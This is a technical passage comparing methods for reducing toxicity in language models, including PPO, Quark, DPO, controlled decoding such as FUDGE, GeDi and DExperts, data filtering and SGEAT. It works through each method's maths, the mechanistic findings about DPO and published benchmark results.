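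Step 5 uses a limit on the size of each change. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the text, and A is its advantage, PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2.

Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.9, but the model writes "idiot" and the classifier gives the sentence only 0.1. The advantage is about −0.8, so PPO lowers the probability of "idiot". Once the probability has dropped by 20%, from 0.087 to 0.070, the clipped formula gives no benefit for lowering it further in that round. At this pace, the probability would take ten rounds to fall below 1%. The limit is useful because the advantages come from a small sample of texts, and a large step could damage the model's writing.

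Unlike DAPT, PPO trains the model directly against the insult, but it learns only from text the model generates. In 100 continuations of this prompt, "idiot" would appear about nine times, but a slur with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear. Training prompts that provoke abuse therefore give the algorithm more to learn from.

### Quark

Quark, a method from 2022, keeps the cycle of writing and scoring but replaces PPO's update with ordinary next-token training:

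1. The model continues a set of prompts, a toxicity classifier scores the continuations, and all of them go into a growing pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into equal groups, for example five. Each group has its own label, a new token in the vocabulary.
3. The model trains on continuations from every group, with the group's label before the prompt. A KL penalty keeps it close to the starting model.
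4. The model writes new continuations with the label of the least toxic group, and the cycle repeats.

After training, Quark adds the least toxic group's label to every prompt. It needs no value model, and the toxic samples are useful because the model learns from them what to leave out when a prompt has that label.

Quark resembles the labelling method that barely worked in *RealToxicityPrompts*, but it labels the model's own continuations instead of web documents. It also keeps generating new samples under the best label and sorting them again. A text that counted as clean early on can fall into a worse group later, so the standard for the best label becomes stricter.

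### DPO

DPO removes both the reward model and the sampling during training. It relies on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, from which one can work out a loss on pairs of texts. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give this loss as

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability of the preferred text under the model in training, divided by its probability under the frozen starting model. N is the same ratio for the rejected text. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the preferred, polite text twice as likely and the rejected, toxic text a quarter as likely, P/N is 8. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.59.

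The DPO loss depends only on the quotient P/N. If the polite text becomes half as likely and the toxic one 16 times less likely, the quotient is again 8, so the loss is the same. DPO can therefore make the preferred text less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected text falls by a larger factor.

To get pairs of texts that differed in toxicity, Lee and colleagues prompted GPT-2 medium with sentences from Wikipedia articles. The model's normal continuation was the preferred text. For the rejected text, they used PPLM to steer the same model towards toxicity instead of away from it. This produced 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after training on about 6,000 of them. Its average toxicity on a set of very provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

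### What changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues found that DPO had produced this large reduction without erasing what the model knew about insults. They looked at the roughly 98,000 neurons in GPT-2 medium's feed-forward layers. The more closely the current hidden state matches a neuron's input weights, the higher the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the hidden state. Some output vectors make particular kinds of words more likely.

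To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states for 561,808 labelled comments. The classifier's weights define a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to toxicity. The researchers then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with that direction. One of these promoted swearwords, another "idiots", "stupid" and "whining", and a third "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

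The toxic vectors were practically the same after DPO. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the model. The toxic neurons responded less strongly because many tiny weight changes, spread over the layers, shifted the hidden state so that it matched these neurons' input weights less well. The toxic vectors remain in the model, and Lee and colleagues could bring back toxic output by activating them again.

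One of their examples shows how shallow the change can be. Before DPO, the model's most likely next word after "So I'm starting to think she's full of" was a swearword. After DPO, the most likely word was "it", but the swearword still ranked third.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) agree that the weights hardly change but dispute that a few toxic neurons explain the drop in toxicity. They used activation patching, which tests cause and effect more directly. In the original model, they set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO, left everything else unchanged, and measured toxicity again.

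They first patched the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction. They then patched all the neurons whose contribution to that direction had fallen during DPO, just over half of the neurons in each model. The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity each patch reproduced. The second column of results is derived from their published scores.

| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons with a reduced contribution |
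|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |

The bypassed neurons account for about a quarter of the effect in the model that Lee and colleagues studied, and for very little in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts in a huge number of neurons. Neurons that promote toxicity become less active, and those that suppress it become more active. The remaining neurons, a little under half, shift slightly in the toxic direction and cancel part of the gain. The larger patch leaves out these neurons, which probably explains how its effect could exceed 100%.

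The earlier study also found some causal evidence: subtracting a single toxic vector from the last layer reproduced about 60% of DPO's effect. But the researchers chose the strength of the subtraction, so the change could be much larger than any the neuron produces on its own. The experiment shows that the direction matters for toxicity, but doesn't show that DPO works mainly through that neuron.

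Yang and colleagues also tested their explanation by imitating DPO without training. They shifted the activations of many neurons slightly, according to whether each neuron's output vector pointed towards or away from toxicity. At a moderate setting, this matched or beat DPO's toxicity scores in all four models. As a side effect, it reduced the overlap between the models' continuations and real Wikipedia text by 6% to 11% compared with DPO.

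Both studies examine DPO. DAPT and SGEAT use a different loss, so the finding that toxic vectors remain after training may not apply to them in the same form.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same models

Two methods can also reduce toxicity by a similar amount but change a model in different ways. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B. They fine-tuned the models on dialogues in which someone answers hateful remarks with a reasoned objection, known as a counter-narrative. For reinforcement learning, they used a hate-speech classifier to provide the reward.

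They tested the models on 5,549 toxic prompts. The share of toxic responses from RedPajama fell from 13% to 9% with fine-tuning and 10% with reinforcement learning. For Falcon it fell from 10% to 8% with either method. (The published table gives these values as 0.13 and so on under a percent sign, but 0.13% would be only seven responses, so they are almost certainly fractions.)

The researchers then used gradients to estimate how much each word of the prompt influenced the response. In the original models, a few words had most of the influence. Fine-tuning spread the influence more evenly across the prompt, while reinforcement learning barely changed the pattern. In one example, the prompt insulted a woman named Joanna. The fine-tuned model objected, while the model trained with reinforcement learning described her character.

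Either fine-tuning itself or the training data could make a model use the whole prompt. A counter-narrative has to respond to what the other person said, whereas a hate-speech classifier rewards any harmless reply. Fine-tuning on harmless replies that ignore the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

### When training becomes cheaper than decoding

Training takes a lot of computation once, while controlled decoding adds a little to every generated token. We can roughly estimate when the two totals are equal by counting arithmetic operations. A model with N weights needs about 2N operations to process one token and about 6N to train on one, because the backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

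One DAPT pass over D tokens therefore costs about 6ND operations. DExperts with two guides the size of the base model adds 2 × 2N = 4N operations per generated token. The total costs are equal after

6ND / 4N = 1.5D

generated tokens. N cancels out, so the result is the same for a small model and a large one. With D = 63 million, it is about 95 million tokens, or some 317,000 answers of 300 tokens each. A busy chat service would get there quickly. A research project might not, since the main DExperts test generated at most 5 million tokens per method.

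This estimate excludes training the experts and assumes a single DAPT pass, although the original procedure used three. Liu and colleagues trained their expert on 91.9 million tokens and their anti-expert on 10.3 million, for a total of about 102 million. The table shows how the result changes if both models train for one epoch.

| Assumptions | Tokens generated before DAPT is cheaper |
|---|---|
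| One DAPT pass, guide training ignored | 95 million |
| Three DAPT passes, guide training ignored | 286 million |
| One DAPT pass, same-size guides | 0 |
| Three DAPT passes, same-size guides | 132 million |
| Three DAPT passes, GPT-2 Small guides for GPT-2 Large | 1.6 billion |

With guides the same size as the base model and one DAPT pass, DExperts always uses more compute than DAPT, because training the guides alone takes 1.6 times as much. With small guides, DExperts uses less total compute for a long time. A developer can also reuse one pair of guides for several base models with the same vocabulary, while DAPT must be repeated for each one.

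By the same rules, the simplest version of SGEAT takes at most about as much compute as three DAPT passes, including text generation. DPO needs about 8N operations per token of training text, because the frozen model also processes each text. PPO needs about 20N per token if the reward and value models are as large as the main model and each sample is used for one update. Using a small toxicity classifier as the reward model lowers this somewhat.

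Operation counts also don't include the memory that training needs. Wang and colleagues report that their 530-billion-parameter model needed 16 GPUs to generate text but 280 for the backward pass. A developer who can run a model of that size may be unable to train it, no matter how many tokens the service generates.

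## Do controlled decoding and RLHF aim at the same outputs?

In theory, controlled decoding and RLHF can aim at the same outputs. RLHF trains a model towards a particular distribution over texts, and controlled decoding could sample from that distribution without changing any weights. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe training and decoding as two ways of approximating the same distribution. Neither approximation is exact, and the errors in controlled decoding help explain why strong steering makes text less fluent.

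### The distribution RLHF aims for

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of text y under the starting model and π(y) its probability under the model in training. The RLHF objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, is then

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

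The values of p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum, and any other model scores lower by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives the same result by treating the starting model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and π* as the updated belief.

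β determines how strongly the reward counts. Suppose the reward is a classifier's probability that a text is non-toxic. A text with a reward of 0.9 then gains on one with a reward of 0.1 by a factor of exp(0.8/β), which is 2.2 for β = 1 and about 3,000 for β = 0.1.

### The same target, one token at a time

To write a text from π*, a program needs its next-token probabilities. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, obtain them from a value function V. The value of an unfinished text is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish it. The exact rule is

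π*(next token | text so far) = p(next token | text so far) · V(text so far + next token) / V(text so far)

Under π*, the probability of an opening is the total probability of all texts that begin with it, which is p(opening) · V(opening) / Z. Dividing the longer opening's probability by the shorter one's gives the rule.

If the reward is ln p(non-toxic | y) and β = 1, then exp(r(y)/β) equals p(non-toxic | y), and V is the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic. FUDGE approximates the resulting rule with its classifier for unfinished text. If that classifier were exact, FUDGE would sample from the RLHF optimum without training the language model.

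Because this reward is a logarithm, a text that is certainly toxic gets a probability of zero. If the reward were instead the probability that the text is non-toxic, and β = 0.1, such a text would keep about 1/22,000 of its original weight relative to a perfectly clean one.

Resampling whole texts with a perfect classifier would also reach this target, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that it can be exponentially slower than sampling token by token. Even if π* never more than doubles the probability of any single token, it can multiply the probability of an H-token text by 2ᴴ, and the number of draws needed grows accordingly. The token-level rule avoids this slowdown but requires knowing V.

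### What happens when steering comes too late

A small example shows why V has to account for later tokens. Suppose every text has two tokens. The first is A or B, with a 50% chance of each. The second is toxic 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B, and harmless otherwise.

One way to remove all toxicity is to leave the first token's probabilities unchanged and block the toxic second token. Another is to condition on a non-toxic ending from the start, as the exact rule does. V is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, so conditioning lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.1.

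| | Starting model | Blocking the second token | Conditioning on the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then toxic | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then harmless | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B, then toxic | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then harmless | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence from starting model (nats) | 0 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity under starting model | 1.66 | 2.58 | 1.66 |

Blocking gives a KL divergence of 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.05) + 0.5 · ln(0.50/0.45), or 1.20 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). Conditioning doubles the probability of both harmless texts, so its KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

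Both methods remove all toxicity, but blocking produces "A, then harmless" in half of its texts, although the starting model assigns that combination a low probability. This raises perplexity from 1.66 to 2.58. Conditioning mostly avoids A, the opening that tends to lead to toxic text, and leaves perplexity unchanged in this symmetrical example.

Something similar happens in real text when a model has already written "she's full of" and the decoder then blocks the swearword. Most of the remaining words fit badly. A decoder that looked ahead would have chosen "full of" less often.

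Removing only part of the toxicity changes the model much less. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the distribution closest to the starting model in which at least a share δ of texts pass a classifier. It scales the probabilities of all passing texts up by one factor and those of all failing texts down by another. In the example, allowing 10% of texts to remain toxic lowers the KL divergence from the starting model from 0.69 to 0.37 nats, so removing that last 10% accounts for almost half of the divergence.

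With δ = 1, the formula is again FUDGE's rule, but Meng and colleagues use it for training. They train a small auxiliary model to estimate the chance that an unfinished text will pass, combine it with the language model to approximate the target, and fine-tune the language model towards the result. As the language model's outputs change, they update the estimate and repeat. The same token-level target can therefore guide either decoding or fine-tuning.

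### Where decoding methods depart from the exact rule

A prefix scorer has to predict how the starting model will finish a text, and a classifier trained only on complete texts may not do this. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained on comparisons of complete texts can give unfinished texts any score. In an extreme case, every unfinished text scores zero and the whole score comes from the last token. Decoding with that model has the same effect as blocking the second token in the example, because A and B get the same score.

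Rashid and colleagues count RAD among the methods with this flaw, but the criticism only partly applies, because RAD's loss covers every prefix of a comment. A remaining problem is that people, rather than the base model, wrote those comments. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) show in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that, under certain technical assumptions, FUDGE's training converges towards the right values if the training texts come from the base model.

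Another departure is that RAD predicts an average score and then exponentiates it, whereas the exact value is the average of exp(r/β). (RAD also calls its steering strength β, but it corresponds to 1/β in RLHF, so a strength of 100 means an RLHF β of 0.01.) For example, suppose an opening is equally likely to lead to a harmless ending, with a score of 1, or a toxic one, with a score of 0. Compared with an opening that is always safe, the exact rule halves this opening's probability and then picks the harmless ending. RAD with a strength of 100 cuts the probability by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so it effectively never uses the opening, even though half of its endings are harmless.

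Mudgal and colleagues use the name "controlled decoding" for their own method, a narrower meaning than the one used here. Their method also averages the reward first. They prove that it solves a token-by-token version of the RLHF objective, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the original.

Exponents above 1 have a similar effect. GeDi raises its posterior for the unfinished text to the power of 30. The exact counterpart would raise the finished text's score to that power and then take the average. With a perfect classifier, finished texts score 0 or 1, which the exponent doesn't change, so A would keep its probability of 0.1. Raising the prefix values, 0.1 and 0.9, to the power of 30 eliminates A almost completely. Nearly every text is then "B, then harmless", and the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.80 nats. Perplexity drops to 1.49, lower than the starting model's,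 but only because the outputs have almost no variety. In practice, GeDi's length normalization partly offsets this effect.

### Why rescaling at every token matters

Every decoding method rescales its weights at each position so that the next-token probabilities add up to 1. In the exact rule this is harmless, because the sum at each position equals the value V from the previous position. The factors then cancel along the text, leaving exp(r/β)/Z for the whole text.

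With approximate scores, they don't cancel. In the blocking example, removing the toxic token leaves only 10% of the probability after A. Rescaling turns that 10% back into 100%, so the decoder loses the information that A was a bad choice.

DExperts has the same problem, though less obviously. Before rescaling probabilities to sum to 1, it multiplies a text's base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, taken over all the tokens. Rescaling this product over whole texts would give exactly the RLHF optimum for a reward of ln(P⁺/P⁻) and β = 1/α. But DExperts rescales at each token by an amount that depends on the text so far, so its outputs follow a different distribution. Rashid and colleagues explain that rescaling one token requires a sum over the vocabulary, while rescaling whole texts requires an infeasible sum over every possible text. They show that even a reward model properly trained on prefixes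 gives a ratio of two different RLHF optima, one for texts of the current length and one for texts a token shorter.

Generating many texts side by side can recover the lost information. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that tracks how much probability remains for each partial text before rescaling. The program then copies partial texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. Of 1,000 texts in the example, about 500 begin with A and 500 with B. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so after copying and dropping, about 100 begin with A and 900 with B, which matches the exact target. However, the program has to generate many texts to get one good sample.

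### How small errors add up

Even a good prefix scorer makes small errors, and they can accumulate over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a ban on *c*. The exact rule picks *a* half the time and *b* half the time. If the scorer overrates every text ending in *a* by 10%, the decoder picks *a* 52.4% of the time.

The ban keeps c out of every text, but the distribution of texts differs from the target, and the difference grows with length. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is about 0.08 for texts of 20 tokens and about 0.55 for texts of 1,000. A benchmark with 20-token continuations would hardly reveal the problem.

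A delay in scoring can be just as damaging. If the scorer reflects the text only up to the previous token, it gives every candidate for the next token the same score, and the decoder samples from the unmodified base model. The late score still shows whether the previous token was a mistake, so Rohatgi and colleagues proposed a decoder that sometimes deletes tokens and tries again. This backtracking keeps the scorer's errors from growing with the length of the output, provided the errors meet certain conditions. They tested it on tasks such as balanced brackets and Python test cases, so its effect on toxicity is unknown.

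### Control strength and perplexity in practice

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, measured how fluency changes as steering gets stronger. They ran PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2 medium at many strengths and fitted a line to perplexity against the amount of control. When they steered two gloomy prompts towards positive sentiment, perplexity rose with control for all four methods, by between 6.5 points (DExperts) and 13.7 points (PPLM) for a gain of 10 percentage points in positivity.

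They attribute the loss to steering at unsuitable positions in the text. In one example, PPLM steered a continuation of "The potato" towards military topics. After "one of the world's first", GPT-2 gave higher probability to words about crops and food, but PPLM forced in "war", and the text soon became repetitive.

Their remedy, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator that adjusts the exponent at each position. The simpler version strengthens the steering when the base model's total probability for a list of keywords is above a threshold, and weakens it otherwise. For detoxification the keywords are toxic words, so the decoder steers more strongly when the base model is likely to produce one.

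The table shows results for PPLM and DExperts on two prompts that tend to provoke abuse. Toxicity is the average Perspective probability, and both averages cover all the strengths tested.

| Method | Average toxicity | Average perplexity | Perplexity added per 10-point cut in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 74.6% | 19.6 | – |
| PPLM | 50.0% | 30.6 | 10.0 |
| PPLM with regulator | 43.9% | 21.9 | 0.8 |
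| DExperts | 40.7% | 24.4 | 4.3 |
| DExperts with regulator | 39.3% | 20.2 | 0.5 |

The regulator almost eliminated the increase in perplexity without making the text more toxic on average. Variety fell slightly, with distinct-1 dropping from 0.31 to 0.28 for PPLM.

This seems to contradict the two-token example, because CAT-PAW intervenes only just before a toxic word. The likely explanation is that the original methods steer at every position using unreliable scores. An exact value function would barely change the probabilities where none of the likely words affects the risk of toxicity, and the regulator has a similar effect because it weakens the steering there. The test also provides little evidence about looking ahead. For example, one prompt ends in "called me", so the abuse would start with the next word.

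### Best-of-K and the RLHF optimum

Best-of-K comes close to the RLHF target. It solves the RLHF problem exactly for a reward based on a text's toxicity rank instead of its score. Best-of-K multiplies a text's probability by K · (1 − F)^(K − 1), where F is again the share of texts that score no higher for toxicity. The RLHF optimum has the same factor when the reward is ln(1 − F) and β = 1/(K − 1).

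The KL divergence of best-of-K sampling from the base model is ln K − (K − 1)/K if no two texts have the same score, or 0.64 nats for K = 4. If 10% of the base model's texts are toxic, resampling with a perfect classifier removes them all with a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. The divergence of best-of-4 is about six times as large because it also chooses between harmless texts.

Mudgal and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical result that best-of-K is almost optimal for the RLHF objective. The result is by Yang and colleagues, a different group from the Yang and colleagues who studied DPO. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, Mudgal and colleagues rewarded longer answers, since length can be measured without error. Best-of-K achieved more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence. They calculated best-of-K's divergence with the formula above, which can overstate the true value,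 so the comparison may understate best-of-K's advantage.

### Why a trained model can miss the target too

An RLHF-trained model reaches π* only if its network can represent that distribution and training finds the right weights. Zhao and colleagues measured how far several methods were from a known target. In one task, they steered a 33-million-parameter model that wrote children's stories towards toxicity, as one might to find rare failures. In the other, they steered GPT-2 medium towards one-star reviews.

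They measured the KL divergence in both directions. KL(method ‖ target) is large if the method produces texts that are improbable under the target, and KL(target ‖ method) is large if the method rarely or never produces texts that are probable under the target.

| Method | Toxic stories: method ‖ target | Toxic stories: target ‖ method | Reviews: method ‖ target | Reviews: target ‖ method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
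| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Zhao and colleagues' prefix scorer | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

PPO came much closer to the target than FUDGE on toxic stories, but the two were about equal on reviews, given PPO's large margin of error. The best prefix scorer matched or beat PPO in three of the four columns. On stories, PPO had the lowest divergence in the direction it minimizes but covered less of the target distribution than the prefix scorer. Detoxification should be easier than either task because most ordinary text is already non-toxic. The results therefore show that both methods can miss the target, but not how far off they would be in ordinary use.

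Developers may also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. A model stopped this way is not necessarily close to π* for any particular β.

Finally, π* may be the wrong target. Korbak and colleagues distinguish failing to approximate the target from defining it incorrectly, and the second error affects both training and decoding. If a reward model overrates a text by 0.3, then at β = 0.1 π* makes that text 20 times as likely as it should be relative to other texts, and at β = 0.05 about 400 times. Some of these errors are hard to avoid because people disagree about which text is better. In two RLHF studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other only 68% and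 72% of the time.

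## How does decoding control compare with training on cleaner text?

In experiments on the same model, DExperts removed far more toxicity than further training on clean text did. But generation took about three times as long with DExperts, and one study found that it made the model much worse at ordinary language tasks. Results for other decoding methods depend so heavily on the set-up that PPLM comes first in one comparison and last in another.

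### The DExperts comparison

Liu and colleagues made a comparison in 2021 that later papers often reuse. They applied each method to GPT-2 Large and generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, but tested PPLM on only 1,000 prompts because it was slow. The times are for one continuation of up to 20 tokens.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
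|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.334 |

DAPT and DExperts produced text of about equal perplexity, but only about a third as many prompts led to a toxic continuation with DExperts. GeDi also produced less toxic text than DAPT, but with nearly twice the perplexity. DAPT has the advantage of running as fast as the unmodified model.

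The methods used different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decoding from that of training. DAPT used 63 million tokens of clean web text. The DExperts guides used about 102 million tokens of human-labelled comments, a tenth of which were toxic. DAPT's data included no toxic examples, so part of DExperts' lead may come from having them, and a training method could use them too. Liu and colleagues also chose α = 2 for DExperts after looking at how toxicity and perplexity changed with α, while DAPT used one fixed recipe.

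Human raters agreed with the ranking at the top of the table. For 120 prompts, Liu and colleagues paired continuations from DExperts with continuations from GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. Three people judged each of the 960 pairs. They rated DExperts less toxic more often than each alternative. They chose it over unmodified GPT-2 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent.

The 10% gap in the human ratings cannot be compared directly with the fourfold drop in toxicity probability. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, while the raters saw one random continuation from each model. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that only about 3% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic, so most of the pairs the raters saw would contain no toxic text.

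### Why PPLM fails in one test and works in another

PPLM did almost nothing in that comparison, yet Gehman and colleagues had found it the best of five methods a year earlier. These are their toxicity probabilities:

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Toxicity labels in training | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Word filter | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 |
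| DAPT | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The word filter gives every word on a list of slurs and swearwords a probability of zero. Vocabulary shifting learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic or non-toxic text, then adds a fixed amount to its logit. Both treat a token the same way in every context, and neither reduced toxicity much. DAPT lowered toxicity when Gehman and colleagues trained on the least toxic documents, and raised it when they trained on the most toxic 2%, with toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rising to 0.77.

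The two PPLM experiments shared most of PPLM's settings, including ten updates per token, but they differed in several ways that could matter:

| Setting | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model steered by PPLM | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
| Unmodified model for comparison | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large |
| Toxicity classifier | Released by PPLM's developers | Retrained for the larger model |
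| Step size | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Sampling with PPLM | 10 most likely tokens | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
| Continuations per prompt with PPLM | 10 | 25 |
| Prompts with PPLM | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The drop from 0.48 to 0.17 overstates PPLM's effect, because the first figure comes from 25 continuations per prompt and the second from 10. If every prompt were equally risky, unmodified GPT-2 Small would score about 0.23 on 10 continuations. Because some prompts are riskier than others, its actual score would be between 0.23 and 0.48.

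Sampling from the ten most likely tokens also excludes many insults before PPLM has any effect. Deng and Raffel measured a toxicity probability of 0.257 for unmodified GPT-2 Large with top-20 sampling, about half of what Liu and colleagues found with nucleus sampling. Some of that gap may be due to changes in Perspective during the two years between the studies. The difference between GPT-2 Small and Medium matters less, since Gehman and colleagues found them similarly toxic.

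Two other studies generated equal numbers of continuations with and without PPLM. On non-toxic prompts, PPLM lowered the toxicity probability from 0.25 to 0.15 in Krause and colleagues' study and from 0.44 to 0.25 in Welbl and colleagues' study. Both are relative reductions of about 40%, compared with 65% in the table above. On toxic prompts, Welbl and colleagues saw it fall only from 0.87 to 0.76. PPLM probably has a moderate effect on non-toxic prompts and a weak one on toxic prompts.

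Liu and colleagues' finding of no effect at all is harder to explain. Their step size was ten times larger, so PPLM should have changed the text more. The most likely cause is the classifier. GPT-2 Large has longer hidden states than GPT-2 Medium, so the released classifier didn't fit, and Liu and colleagues trained a new one with the old training settings. If its gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, larger steps would damage the text without making it less toxic. The rise in perplexity from 25.5 to 32.6 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a few broken texts can raise an average a lot, as Liu and colleagues saw when they used PPLM to steer sentiment.

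Tuning may have contributed, since they chose the step size from five values using only twenty prompts. With twenty prompts, a toxicity probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to distinguish most settings. The PPLM row in their table is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works when properly tuned.

### Filtering the data or filtering the output

Welbl and colleagues compared data filtering with classifier rejection on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained it from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text, and trained three more versions on filtered copies. Each copy left out documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The table gives toxicity probabilities with and without the four-sample rejection filter described earlier.

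| Highest score allowed in training data | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Toxic prompts, with rejection | Non-toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Removing the most toxic 15% of documents produced more than half of the total improvement from data filtering on both kinds of prompt. Removing another 63% produced the rest. Rejection alone did better than the strictest data filter. It also works on a finished model, whereas each new filtering threshold required about five days of training on 128 specialised processors. However, rejection can require generating up to four times as much text for each answer.

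Combining data filtering with rejection reduced toxicity more than their separate effects would suggest. On toxic prompts, the strictest data filter cut toxicity probability to 47% of its original value, and rejection cut it to 36%. If these effects multiplied, the combined toxicity probability would be 0.15, but it was 0.08. This is probably because rejection fails mainly when all four samples are toxic. Halving the share of toxic samples makes this 16 times rarer, so a drop from 60% to 30% cuts the chance from 13% to less than 1%.

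Adding PPLM as a third method left the toxicity probability on toxic prompts at 0.08. Data filtering can interfere with methods like PPLM, which detect toxicity from the model's hidden states. After training on the most strictly filtered data, the F1 score of PPLM's classifier fell from 0.78 to 0.73, because a model trained on little abusive text is worse at detecting it.

The strict data filter also substantially reduced the model's general ability. Its loss on C4 rose to roughly that of a model less than a third of its size (417 million parameters) trained on unfiltered data. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Part of the increase in loss was intended, since loss rose most on toxic documents, by 0.9. But it also rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents, which means about 19% higher perplexity on text the model was still meant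 to learn.

None of this was visible in the continuations, which human raters found nearly unchanged in grammar, comprehensibility and relevance for all the methods. Continuing everyday web text is probably too easy a task to reveal what the model has lost. Rejection avoids the problem because it doesn't change the model's weights.

### SGEAT from 126 million to 530 billion parameters

SGEAT, which trains a model on the cleaner half of its own output, did less damage than strict data filtering. Wang and colleagues tested SGEAT and DAPT on five model sizes, using the full set of about 100,000 prompts. They measured perplexity on held-out text from the original training data, and average accuracy on nine language tasks. Each cell lists the figures for the unmodified model, DAPT and SGEAT, in that order.

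| Parameters | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% / 37% / 30% | 17.76 / 17.97 / 19.55 | 46.7 / 46.0 / 46.3 |
| 357 million | 58% / 43% / 36% | 13.18 / 13.33 / 14.39 | 50.0 / 49.9 / 49.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% / 43% / 37% | 10.18 / 10.40 / 11.19 | 54.3 / 54.7 / 54.4 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% / 45% / 38% | 7.86 / 8.12 / 8.91 | 60.0 / 59.1 / 59.1 |
| 530 billion | 59% / 49% / 43% | 6.27 / 7.32 / 7.86 | 64.6 / 63.4 / 62.6 |

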